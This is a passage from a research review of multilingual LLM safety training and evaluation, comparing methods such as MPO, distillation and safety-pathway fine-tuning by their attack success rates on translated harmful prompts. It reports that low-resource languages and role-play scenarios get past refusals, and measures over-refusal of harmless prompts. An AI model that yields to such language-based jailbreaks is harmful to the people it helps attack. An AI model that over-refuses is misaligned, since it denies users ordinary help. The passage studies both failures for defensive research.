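The edit removed about three quarters of Qwen's unsafe answers in Japanese but only two fifths in Bengali. Unsafe answers in Hebrew increased slightly in Llama 3.2 3B and in the 1-billion-parameter version, where they rose from 109 to 115. Changes that small could be chance, but the lack of improvement contrasts with Qwen, where unsafe Hebrew answers halved. Training with MPO worked clearly better than editing in Qwen's two weakest languages, and combining both methods worked better still.

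Scores in maths and on a multilingual exam changed little after the edit in these two models, but as in the layer-swapping study, those tests can't detect over-refusal. Liang and colleagues worked on ordinary chat models, so they showed that editing can strengthen weak refusals, but no one has tested whether it can restore refusals that language training has removed.

### What transplanted safety depends on

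Both repairs take refusal from English safety training, so they can work only if a harmful request in the other language activates something the English mechanism can use. The results mostly fit this. Llama's unsafe rate in Telugu was about 17 points lower for the hybrid than for the language expert, although the added safety data were all in English. Sparse editing had the least effect in Bengali and Hebrew, as expected if those languages share fewer safety neurons with English. But Liang and colleagues did not test statistically whether overlap predicts improvement, and the Hebrew results show that results can differ between models for the same language.

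The most informative failure is Qwen3 8B in Swahili, where the English safety examples did not help either the safety expert or the hybrid. Ordinary safety training also did not help the older Qwen2.5 7B in Swahili, but LASA, which reads the middle layers, did. If Qwen3 resembles its predecessor, it represents harmful Swahili requests in a form close to their English equivalents but lacks a connection from that representation to a refusal, and copying layers does not supply one.

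Aziz and colleagues found a comparable difference between models when they set the threshold at which a prompt should trigger refusal. A threshold based only on high-resource languages made Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 better at refusing harmful prompts while still answering harmless ones, but Llama 3.1 benefited from examples in the target language. A fix that works in one model may therefore need some data in the new language to work in another, even when both can detect the harm.

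## Whether safety training on translated data works

Safety training on translated data failed in Kamba in Shen and colleagues' experiment but worked in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese in later studies. Shen and colleagues trained a base model, whereas the later studies mostly started from chat models that already refused well in English. Results in the later studies also depend on how the training answers handle requests and whether the data include harmless requests. In one 2026 study, training on a stronger model's answers in ten languages made some models less safe.

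### The reward gap

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, first measured how strongly three chat models prefer safe answers to unsafe ones in each language. They took 100 questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public English dataset that gives a safe and an unsafe answer to each question, and put them into other languages with Google Translate. For each pair they computed the reward gap

RG = (1/|y₊|) log π(y₊|x) − (1/|y₋|) log π(y₋|x)

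where y₊ is the safe answer, y₋ the unsafe one and |y| the number of tokens in an answer. Longer texts are less probable simply because they have more tokens, and harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, so the formula divides by length.

In English, Llama 3.1 8B had an average gap of 1.58, so a typical token of the safe answer was about 4.9 times (e^1.58) as probable as a typical token of the unsafe answer. In Bengali, the gap was 0.04, so a typical token of the safe answer was about 4% more probable. The table gives the gap and the attack success rate on the same questions.

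| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 / 9% | 2.32 / 0% | 1.87 / 13% |
| Arabic | 0.60 / 15% | 0.76 / 4% | 0.78 / 20% |
| Chinese | 0.36 / 22% | 0.69 / 9% | 1.81 / 9% |
| Korean | 0.29 / 50% | 0.44 / 14% | 0.69 / 21% |
| Swahili | 0.05 / 57% | 0.41 / 26% | 0.20 / 98% |
| Bengali | 0.04 / 55% | 0.42 / 24% | 0.14 / 69% |

A smaller gap usually goes with a higher attack success rate. Zhao and colleagues interpret the small gaps in Bengali and Swahili as a sign of weak safety alignment, and a model that has seen few Bengali refusals would give them little extra probability. But the gap could also be small because the model predicts Bengali too poorly to tell the two answers apart, or because machine translation blurred the difference between them, and the measure can't separate these causes.

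### Pulling the gap towards English

MPO (multilingual reward gap optimisation) uses the English gap as a target for the other languages. For each training pair, it lowers

(β RG_t − RG_en)² + ‖h_en − h_en⁰‖²

Here RG_t is the gap in the target language, RG_en is the gap for the same pair in English, computed with a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a scaling constant. When RG_t is too small, training makes the safe answer more probable and the unsafe one less so. This effect weakens as RG_t approaches the desired value and reverses if RG_t exceeds it. The second term keeps the hidden state at the end of each English prompt, h_en, close to its value in the frozen copy, h_en⁰, to protect the model's abilities in English.

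Zhao and colleagues trained on 100 pairs in each of seven languages and applied nine other methods to the same data. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail, including rates after supervised training and DPO.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Supervised | DPO | MPO | Gemma 2 9B, original | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Arabic | 16.8% | 8.6% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
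| Chinese | 20.3% | 9.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 31.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% | 14.6% | 7.0% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 31.8% | 22.9% | 12.4% | 20.3% | 16.5% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 10.8% | 14.6% | 7.9% |

Supervised training and DPO helped Llama in Bengali but not in Swahili, while MPO cut its Swahili rate by more than two thirds. Supervised training and DPO did better on AdvBench-X, another translated set of harmful requests, where supervised training lowered Llama's Swahili rate from 48.6% to 17.3% and MPO lowered it to 5.4%.

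The method depends on the English gap. When Zhao and colleagues used the Bengali gap as the target, Llama's average attack success rate rose from 31.9% to 58.2%. This is expected, since a target near zero trains the model to treat safe and unsafe answers alike. Replacing each pair's target with a constant equal to the average English gap brought only limited gains. Larger constants made the model safer but damaged its general abilities.

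MPO also worked with imperfect translations. Zhao and colleagues repeated the training with data from three sizes of the NLLB translator, including the 1.3-billion-parameter version that Shen and colleagues had used. MPO had the best results with all three, while the other methods' results varied with the quality of the data. Training can therefore work despite that translator's errors, at least in languages such as Bengali and Swahili. Adding more pairs brought diminishing returns, and too many made some of the other methods worse.

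The gains may come partly from how the tests count answers. An attack counted as failed only if the model gave a meaningful refusal. An irrelevant reply in Swahili therefore counted as a successful attack, and training could lower the attack success rate by replacing such replies with refusals. Llama may also have become more reluctant to answer in general. Its attack success rate fell sharply in English too, which the method is meant to leave largely unchanged. Scores for knowledge, maths and conversation stayed nearly level, but those tests don't measure over-refusal.

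### Training on a stronger model's answers

Another approach is to have a safer model write the answers. This is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the output of a stronger "teacher". In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave about 28,000 XSafety prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini. They used LoRA to fine-tune three smaller chat models on its answers, then tested them on MultiJail. GPT-4o judged each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

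| Model | Original | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The teacher model gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts. Across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the share of unsafe answers rose from 7.2% to 25.3% in Gemma and from 8.0% to 14.1% in Qwen. Gemma deteriorated almost as much in high-resource languages, so the damage was not limited to low-resource ones. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave a similar result, at 19.8%. The unsafe share also rose in three larger models, from 3.2% to 11.6% in Llama 2 13B and from 4.8% to 11.6% in Gemma 3 12B, but only by less than a percentage point in Qwen3 14B.

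Zhang and colleagues say that every student model became less safe, which is too strong for Llama 3. In three of its four training runs, it gave slightly fewer unsafe answers than the original model, but it also gave more invalid answers, and its share of safe answers fell from 77% to about 71%. The increases in unsafe answers from Gemma 2 and Qwen3 8B were consistent across five runs each.

Poor translation is an unlikely explanation, since professional translators had corrected the XSafety prompts and the teacher model, o1-mini, generated its own answers. Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that may reinforce one another. One is that many of the teacher's answers were "boundary" cases, which are safe but discuss a dangerous or offensive subject in detail. When asked whether Hitler had good ideas, o1-mini's answer mentioned motorways and lower unemployment, then explained why they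 could not be separated from his crimes. The Gemma student had learned the form of a nuanced answer but not the judgement behind it, so its answer also condemned Hitler but listed antisemitism among the ideas that had resonated with Germans.

The other proposed causes are that student models magnify the teacher's weaknesses and that narrow training makes them forget some of their earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues consider forgetting the most significant cause, citing a fall of 5 to 8 points in the students' maths scores.

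A follow-up experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the teacher's answers mattered more than forgetting. Another model classified 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals, 33% as boundary cases and 10% as neither. Students trained only on the simple refusals lost about as much maths ability as those trained on all the answers, yet Llama and Qwen became safer than the original models, and Gemma's safety fell much less than before. If forgetting were the main cause, safety should have fallen along with maths. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of boundary cases, because it also removed the "neither" answers, some of which complied with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test for over-refusal, which is an obvious risk when every training example is a refusal.

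### Training only the refusal pathways

Miao and colleagues trained on translated refusals but limited which weights the training could change. To find safety neurons, they gave the model 802 harmful prompts with refusals and 1,000 ordinary prompts with answers. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the response by multiplying its activity by the gradient. In each layer, they selected the neurons that were in the top 3% for refusals but not in the top 3% for ordinary answers. They call a chain of connected safety neurons a safety pathway.

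They connected two neurons in neighbouring layers if the pair was active together more consistently on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. They also connected two neurons if setting the earlier one to its average activity on harmless prompts changed the later one more than doing the same to randomly chosen neurons did.

The training data consisted of harmful English requests with safe answers, plus translations of both. Each training step was

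θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ ∇L)

where θ stands for the model's weights, L for the ordinary supervised loss on the safe answers and η for the step size. The mask m is 1 for weights on the English safety pathway and 0 for all others, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The update covers the whole English pathway, including the parts that other languages don't share, but less than 1% of the model's weights.

The table compares average attack success rates on MultiJail after training different parts of the model.

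| Weights trained | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 31.9% |
| Random pathways of the same size | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| All weights | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| LoRA | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| English safety pathway | 2.5% | 5.0% |

In Llama, most of the improvement came from the translated data. Even training randomly chosen pathways cut the rate from 31.9% to 9.0%, and the safety pathway improved on LoRA by only about a point. In Gemma, the safety pathway tied with LoRA. Targeting that pathway seems to have mattered much more in Qwen3 8B, where the rate was 8.3% with the safety pathway and 24.9% with LoRA. However, Miao and colleagues give the untrained Qwen model's rate as 15.2% in one place and 28.1% in another, so the size of its improvement is unclear.

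With the safety pathway, Llama's attack success rate fell to 10.8% in Bengali and 5.7% in Swahili, compared with 12.4% and 10.8% for MPO. The comparison is rough because the figures for MPO and most of the other methods probably come from the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, which used 700 training pairs. They match that study's figures to the second decimal.

Unlike most work in this area, the study checks for over-refusal, using XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. After training, the refusal rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. All these rates are low, and in Gemma and Llama they are good evidence that the gains did not come from refusing everything. But XSTest was written in English, and Miao and colleagues give only one figure per model, so a model might still refuse too many harmless requests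 in Swahili. They also found almost no refusals on a multilingual exam, but exam questions seldom sound dangerous.

### Translated and local prompts in Indonesian

Translated prompts may cover the wrong dangers even when the language is correct. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues) machine-translated English safety prompts into Indonesian and checked a sample. Prompts from one source read badly, and those from the other referred to people and institutions with little relevance to Indonesia. A native speaker corrected the language and replaced the foreign references, for example changing "Africans" to "Papuans" and the American social security number to its Indonesian equivalent.

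The team then wrote 321 prompts on local subjects such as religious insults, regional separatism and traditional rituals. They used the open model QwQ-32B to produce variations, because the safety filters of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 blocked the more sensitive ones. After manual checks, they had 1,042 local prompts and 1,472 edited translations.

They tested ten models on 500 of these prompts, in every language variety that each model supports. Sailor2 8B was the least safe. It gave unsafe answers to 40.2% of the formal Indonesian prompts, compared with 19.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.4% for Gemma 2 9B. They then fine-tuned Sailor2 with LoRA for one pass through the other 2,014 prompts, all in formal Indonesian and paired with safe answers written by GPT-4o.

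| Language of the test | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 40.2% | 7.0% |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 32.8% | 5.8% |
| Javanese | 39.2% | 9.0% |
| Sundanese | 35.6% | 9.0% |

The training contained no Javanese or Sundanese, but unsafe answers in both fell by about three quarters. On six ordinary Indonesian benchmarks, the largest loss was 0.9 points, on a test of proverbs, and the score on a general exam stayed at 66.3%. The team didn't test whether the model wrongly refused harmless requests, although all the training prompts were potentially harmful. The model did not refuse everything, since 15 of its 33 unsafe answers on misinformation in formal Indonesian remained. The results may somewhat overstate the benefit of the training, because the training and test prompts came from the same pool and could include variations on the same handwritten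 examples.

GPT-4o's answers helped here, whereas o1-mini's answers harmed the models that Zhang and colleagues trained. One likely reason is that the IndoSafety team instructed GPT-4o to write safe answers, while Zhang and colleagues used o1-mini's normal replies. Sailor2 also had far more room to improve. The two models in Zhang and colleagues' study that clearly deteriorated had initially answered only 5% or 6% of prompts unsafely, so imperfect examples could more easily make them worse.

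Sailor2 was trained on a mixture of local and translated prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether local prompts work better than translated ones. In formal Indonesian, unsafe answers fell by 81% on local subjects and 83% on general ones. A version trained only on the translated prompts would have shown whether the local ones were needed.

Some other work supports using local data. Lemofouet and colleagues describe CultureGuard, a culturally adapted dataset of 386,000 examples in nine languages. A classifier trained on it detected unsafe non-English text better than classifiers trained on translated English data. This result is for classifiers and may not apply to chat models that have to refuse.

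Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turn harmful prompts into templates with blanks, translate the templates, and fill the blanks with local names and other entities, which can make the result harmful or harmless. Their corpus covers 60 languages. They report that localised prompts exposed failures that translated ones missed, and that adding the templates to training improved safety outside English. This may be compatible with Oppong and colleagues' finding that literal and adapted prompts have near-identical representations, because changing a name or institution may matter more than changing a phrase.

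### Singlish and the need for harmless examples

Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore, is a useful test because models can draw on their knowledge of English. Even so, *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3 8B refused only 15.6% of toxic Singlish prompts. SEA-Lion, a version of the model adapted for Southeast Asia, refused 9.3%.

Lim and colleagues trained SEA-Lion without translated text. They took posts from a Singaporean forum and from Reddit, put them into conversational prompts and had GPT-4o write refusals for the toxic ones. Each method used 25,000 examples. The table shows refusal rates on new prompts and the share of toxic prompts that got a toxic answer.

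| Training | Toxic answers | Toxic prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Supervised | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Supervised, then KTO on toxic prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| Supervised, then KTO on all prompts | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |

The last three models behave almost identically on toxic prompts but differ greatly on harmless ones. DPO needs pairs of answers, which Lim and colleagues had only for toxic prompts, and a model can do well on toxic prompts by refusing everything. KTO doesn't need pairs, so Lim and colleagues could also train on the harmless prompts, and over-refusal almost disappeared when they did.

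The abstract claims a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the best model's measured toxicity rate fell by 83%. Many of the remaining "toxic" answers must be refusals, since the toxicity and refusal rates in the last row add up to more than 100%. The toxicity classifier probably flagged these refusals because they repeated offensive words.

### English data or translated data

Translated data are worth the effort only if English data alone don't work as well, which seems to depend on the model. Miao and colleagues also trained the safety pathway on English data alone. In Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average attack success rate on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%, and adding translated data lowered it only slightly further, to 2.3%. In Qwen3 8B, the rate was 23.4% with English data alone and 8.3% with translated data added. Similarly, in the LASA study, ordinary safety training without Swahili data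 did little to make the older Qwen2.5 7B safer in Swahili.

A small experiment on a reasoning model supports the same conclusion. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, Al Sahili describes a five-week project from January 2026 for the training organisation BlueDot. She fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning in the user's language, using a safety dataset of about 1,000 examples. An automatic judge rated the model's answers to harmful requests in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi.

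| Training data | Safe answers, StrongREJECT | Safe answers, JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English only | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated prompts, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated prompts and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Translating the prompts alone brought most of the gain over English-only training, although Al Sahili emphasises the value of translating the reasoning. Translating the reasoning as well added 1 to 2 points, which could be chance, and the results in Hindi were less consistent than the averages. The experiment is preliminary because it covered only one small model and five fairly well-resourced languages.

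A model that already recognises the harm may need only a few dozen examples in the target language, like those Aziz and colleagues used to reset the refusal threshold. That requires far less translation than training does.

### Languages with very little text

Safety training can also work in languages absent from the safety data. Miao and colleagues left each of five languages in turn out of Gemma's safety training. The attack success rate in Nepali still fell from 13.7% to 2.9% when Nepali was left out, while the rate in Bengali fell only from 13.0% to 7.3% when Bengali was. They had suggested that languages with little pretraining text, such as Nepali, might depend more on safety examples of their own. Evidently, having little pretraining text does not always prevent safety training from carrying over, although Nepali may benefit from its close relation to Hindi.

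Attack success rates can be misleading when a model knows too little of a language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a rate of 94.9% for Qwen3 8B in Swahili on MultiJail before distillation, but Zhang and colleagues, using the same model and test, found that 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid. Most of the supposed successes were therefore probably nonsense. After distillation, the share of invalid answers fell by about 10 points and the share of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount, so training had made the model better at answering in Swahili but not yet at refusing.

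Few of the experiments test languages with even fewer resources. Ivanova notes that Yoruba is the only truly low-resource language among the 14 in PolyRefuse, and the lowest-resource languages in MultiJail are Swahili and Javanese. IndoSafety's training helped in Javanese and Sundanese, but Sailor2 already supported both. The team left Minangkabau, the dataset's third regional language, out of the tuning test because Sailor2 doesn't support it. For languages a model barely understands, the main direct evidence is still the failure in Kamba, and nobody has repeated that experiment with MPO or a stronger chat model.

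## How to tell genuine from superficial safety

A model shows genuine safety in a language when it refuses harmful requests because it detects the harm. It should then refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones, and continue to do so when the wording changes and after ordinary further training. Safety is superficial when an apparently safe result has any other cause. The refusal rate on harmful prompts can't distinguish the two, so researchers need several tests that rule out different explanations.

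### Scoring three kinds of reply

Scoring refusals, harmful answers and irrelevant replies separately, as Shen and colleagues did, keeps nonsense from counting as either safe or harmful. In *TukaBench*, native speakers sorted replies from five models to 50 harmful prompts in this way. The table gives their majority verdicts for four of the six languages.

| Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Off-target or incoherent |
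|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% |
| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% |

Going by harmful answers alone, the models look safer in Amharic than in Swahili, although they refused only a quarter as often.

The three counts can still mislead if researchers exclude irrelevant replies and calculate refusals as a share of the rest. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four open models 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. Qwen2.5 7B refused 25 of the Somali requests, answered 4 and gave 71 unclear replies. Gemma 2 9B refused 60, answered 10 and gave 30 unclear replies. Both models refused about 86% of the requests to which they gave a clear reply, but Qwen gave only 29 clear replies, compared with Gemma's 70. When Dahir gave Qwen 50 harmless Somali prompts, none of its replies was on topic.

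### Checking comprehension

A more direct check is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, to translate the request into English or summarise what the user wants. A bilingual speaker then compares the result with the original. If the model describes a harmful request correctly but answers it anyway, poor comprehension is unlikely to be the cause. If it refuses a request it can't describe, it probably reacted to a few familiar words or tends to refuse in general.

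No study of refusal in low-resource languages seems to have run this check on every prompt. The harmless Somali prompts in Dahir's study come closest. Gemma's replies were on topic for 62% of them and helpful for 32%, while Llama 3.1 8B's were on topic for 6% and helpful for 2%. Llama refused all the harmful English requests but only 7 of the Somali ones, and 81 of its replies to the Somali ones were unclear, so most of its failures in Somali probably come from poor command of the language. However, the harmless prompts may understate comprehension, because a helpful answer requires the model to write Somali as well as read it.

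Translation checks can mislead because a model may refuse to translate a harmful request that it understands. The *TukaBench* team met so many refusals from commercial models when translating its prompts that it used an open model for Yoruba. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing comprehension on a harmless prompt with similar vocabulary. An instruction to translate may also bring out understanding that the model doesn't use when it answers normally, much as ChatGPT became safer when Wang and colleagues told it to think in English.

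Multiple-choice questions can test a model without requiring it to write fluently. In *LinguaSafe*, a safety benchmark with 45,000 entries in 12 languages, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) show a model five prompts and ask which are unsafe. They weight the answers by severity, counting a prompt about a severe crime as 1, a medium-risk one as 0.8 and a minor one as 0.6. This tests recognition of harm separately from refusal, but the model is told to look for harm, as it wouldn't be by an ordinary user.

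Mixing English into the prompt gives another clue. *TukaBench* includes prompt versions that switch between English and an African language within a sentence, as many bilingual speakers do. For the six models in the main results, these versions drew fewer off-target replies and, on average, slightly fewer harmful answers, so refusals increased. The English may have helped the models interpret requests they were already able to refuse, but the English words could also have triggered refusals on their own.

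### Matched harmless prompts

*XSTest* (2023) is the standard test of over-refusal. It has 250 safe English prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts made with the smallest possible edits. A question about how to kill a Python process, for example, becomes one about how to kill a person. As *CourtGuard* (2026) explains, the pairs show whether a system responds to the intent of a request or to its keywords. A simple measure of discrimination is

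D = R_harmful − R_harmless

where R_harmful and R_harmless are the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts that the model refuses. Aziz and colleagues use the same measure and call it refusal selectivity. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing.

Suppose that two models each refuse 60 of 100 harmful prompts, and that a researcher then gives them 100 matched harmless ones.

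| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 60 | 60 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 5 | 55 |
| Discrimination, D | 55 | 5 |
| Share of all refusals that were of harmful prompts | 92% | 52% |

The two models would appear equally safe in a test with only harmful prompts. With 100 prompts of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for D runs from about 45 to 66 for model A and from about −9 to 19 for model B. Model B's result is consistent with refusing slightly more than half of all requests regardless of content, so only model A's refusals are evidence that the model recognises harm.

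Real models differ almost as much. In the table, the Somali figures come from Dahir and the others from Aziz and colleagues.

| Model and language | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Somali | 60% | 4% | 56 |
| Aya-23 8B, Somali | 5% | 34% | −29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Sinhala | 41.4% | 11.6% | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Yoruba | 43.5% | 39.8% | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Burmese | 40.2% | 8.0% | 32.2 |
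| Llama 3.1 8B, Burmese, with AdaSteer | 91.3% | 92.2% | −0.9 |

AdaSteer adjusts a model's hidden states as the model answers, and was calibrated here with a few Burmese examples. It destroyed Llama's existing ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, though it would look like a near-complete repair if tested only on harmful prompts.

Neither study used matched prompts, so a positive D may reflect only a reaction to alarming words. Qwen's D in Somali was 13, as it refused 25% of harmful prompts and 12% of harmless ones, but none of its replies to the harmless prompts were on topic. On the matched pairs in *TukaBench*, GPT-4o's D works out to 50 in English, 44 in Swahili and 21 in Igbo. It refused 45% to 49% of harmless prompts across these languages, but its refusals of harmful ones fell from 95% in English to 70% in Igbo.

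D also doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) tested two models on XSTest in English and 11 other languages. In Turkish, Llama 3.1 8B refused 69.5% of unsafe prompts and 10.7% of safe ones, while Qwen2.5 7B refused 75.1% and 20.6%. Their D values are similar (59 and 55). But compared with English, Llama refused 28 points fewer unsafe prompts, while Qwen's main change was that it refused more safe prompts, up from 6.4% to 20.6%. Researchers should therefore report both rates along with D.

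Frequent over-refusal can make a model look safest in the languages where its judgement is worst. Ning and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had lower vulnerability scores in Arabic (about 7) and Thai (about 6) than in English (14), but it also had high rates of over-refusal in Arabic and Thai. They suggest its training may have included too few borderline harmless examples in those two languages.

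Training can also reduce over-refusal in languages it doesn't cover. Neuwinger and colleagues tested models on harmless prompts that differed minimally from harmful ones, before and after training on their multilingual templates. In Basque, which they had left out of the training, over-refusal fell from 22.1% to zero in the open model Apertus and from 22.0% to 4.9% in Llama, so a general reluctance to answer can't explain any safety gains in these models. But a low rate isn't always a good sign. Before the training, another open model, Olmo, refused 44.3% of the harmless prompts in Bengali but 6.5% in Amharic, possibly because it understood too little Amharic to notice anything alarming.

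Translation can also spoil the pairs. Some XSTest prompts rely on an English word with two meanings, such as "kill". If a language has separate verbs for ending a program and killing a person, the translated safe prompt no longer sounds dangerous. Over-refusal then falls and D rises even though the model has not changed.

### Reworded and locally written prompts

A genuinely safe model should also refuse harmful requests that users phrase in their own way. A model that refuses only the stock phrasing of English benchmarks may fail to refuse prompts from native speakers. Ning and colleagues therefore combined translated prompts, translations adapted to local culture and text collected from speakers of each language. *TukaBench* compares translated benchmark prompts with versions adapted to African settings and with 343 prompts originally written by contributors in Nigeria. The table shows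 how often DeepSeek 3.2 gave a harmful answer.

| Prompts | English | Average of seven African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Translated from the benchmark | 0% | 19% |
| Adapted to African settings | 12% | 20% |
| Written locally | 22% | 20% |

The gap between languages disappeared when the prompts used local content, but only because DeepSeek did worse in English. Its rate in the African languages barely changed. The adapted prompts may be harder, since they are more detailed than the originals and not strictly equivalent to them, and the team had removed local prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused. Researchers need to run local prompts in English as well, or they may mistake the difficulty of a prompt for a weakness of the model in that language.

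Complicated wording can produce the opposite error. Al Sahili and colleagues also used WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests hidden in long role-play scenarios. Llama refused 28.9% of them in English and 56.7% in Bengali, while Qwen refused 18.9% and 60.0%. Even when the models didn't refuse, their answers outside English were less harmful on average. Al Sahili and colleagues attribute this to the models following the scenarios less competently. A model that fails to follow a trick is safe from it for now, but may lose that protection as its Bengali improves.

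### Repetition after harmless training

Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 ordinary instructions, and a similar experiment can test how durable refusals are. A researcher measures D in the low-resource language and in English, trains the model on harmless data and measures D again. If D falls much further in the low-resource language than in English, refusals there were probably more superficial.

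The English comparison is essential because harmless training can weaken refusals even in English, as it did in Gemma 3 1B. The starting level also matters, since D can fall further from 80 than from 20. Comparing the fraction that remains, D_after / D_before, helps account for this, although the ratio is unreliable when D_before is small.

Damage from training can look like durable safety, as it did in Qwen3 0.6B after Hindi training. Scoring irrelevant replies separately and running the harmless prompts again would reveal such damage. A general tendency to refuse could also survive further training, so durability is evidence of genuine safety only in a model that distinguishes well between harmful and harmless prompts.

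### Activation tests

A model's hidden states can show that it recognizes harm even when its answers don't. If they separate harmful prompts from matched harmless ones, the model has at least some information about harm. It may still not use that information, so researchers also strengthen or remove the refusal direction to test whether it does.

Two controls make the evidence stronger. Aziz and colleagues compared their classifier, trained on high-resource languages, with a random direction calibrated on the same low-resource examples, and the classifier did better in all three models. They also tested it on other benchmarks, where its accuracy varied. For Llama 3.1 8B on IndoSafety, accuracy was 56% (chance is 50%) and 71% after calibration with one example. The best classifier for Gemma 2 9B reached 90%. Good separation on one set of prompts may therefore not carry over to another.

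Testing an intervention also requires harmless prompts, because pushing a model towards refusal can make it refuse everything, as AdaSteer did in Burmese. All these tests require access to a model's internal computations, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial systems.

### Errors from translation

Al Sahili and colleagues designed their translation method to preserve the meaning of test prompts. They translated seven English test sets, five of them on safety or conversation, into 11 languages. A reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote three sets of translation instructions, and the team tested each with five translation models on 70 Thai items. They chose the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the full job and instructed it to make requests neither safer nor more harmful. Software checked the output format. For two of the test sets, GPT-4o retranslated the failures from the English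 originals, which reduced the number of failures from 978 to four.

A correct format doesn't guarantee a correct translation. Further checks found 274 items (1.2%) still in English, most of them from XSTest. These items would make a model look safer than it is in the target language, so the team excluded them from its comparisons.

The team used another model, Gemma 3 12B, to classify every version of each prompt as harmful or harmless and so check whether translation had changed the intent. For 6.7% of the prompts that Gemma labelled harmful in English, its label changed to harmless after translation. Some of these changes must be Gemma's errors, because its labels matched the original ones on only 88.7% of the English prompts. Its agreement with the original labels was at most 3.5 percentage points lower on the translations, which suggests that translation itself changed relatively few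 labels. The team had also planned for bilingual reviewers to check 165 translations but had no results to report.

The effect of softened prompts on a refusal rate is easy to calculate. If translation turns a share s of the harmful prompts into harmless ones, the measured rate is

R_measured = (1 − s) R_harmful + s R_harmless

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. If s is 6.7%, the measured rate is 84.3%, so translation alone creates an apparent drop of almost 6 points, which is much too small to explain Llama's 28-point drop in Turkish. If s is 30%, the measured rate falls to 64.5%, and translation could account for much of a reported safety gap.

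Error rates can be far higher in languages with less text. Ning and colleagues checked 500 machine-translated prompts in each of two languages and found errors in 71% of the Bengali prompts and 36% of the Malay ones. Their method, in which a language model checks each translation against the purpose of the test and revises it if necessary, cut the rates to 12% and 3%. They don't report how many of these errors changed the harmful intent, and some may have been awkward phrasing or missing local detail. Garbled prompts also draw irrelevant replies, which a researcher may mistake for a lack of comprehension by the model.

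### Errors in judging replies

Many studies translate a model's replies back into English for an automatic judge. Translation can turn broken text into fluent English, which makes a useless reply look like a harmful answer. It can also garble a clear refusal. Hawkins and colleagues found such losses of meaning most often in Irish and Tagalog. Al Sahili and colleagues avoided this step by giving their judge the original replies next to the English version of the prompt, but this method depends on how well the judge reads the language.

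LLM judges are often unreliable at assessing replies in low-resource languages. GPT-4.1, the main judge for *TukaBench*, agreed with the majority of native speakers on 80% of Swahili replies, but on only 58% of Igbo replies and 57% of Amharic ones. Newer judges did only slightly better. Average agreement across six languages was 65% for GPT-4.1, 70% for Gemini 3.5 and 68% for Claude Opus 5.

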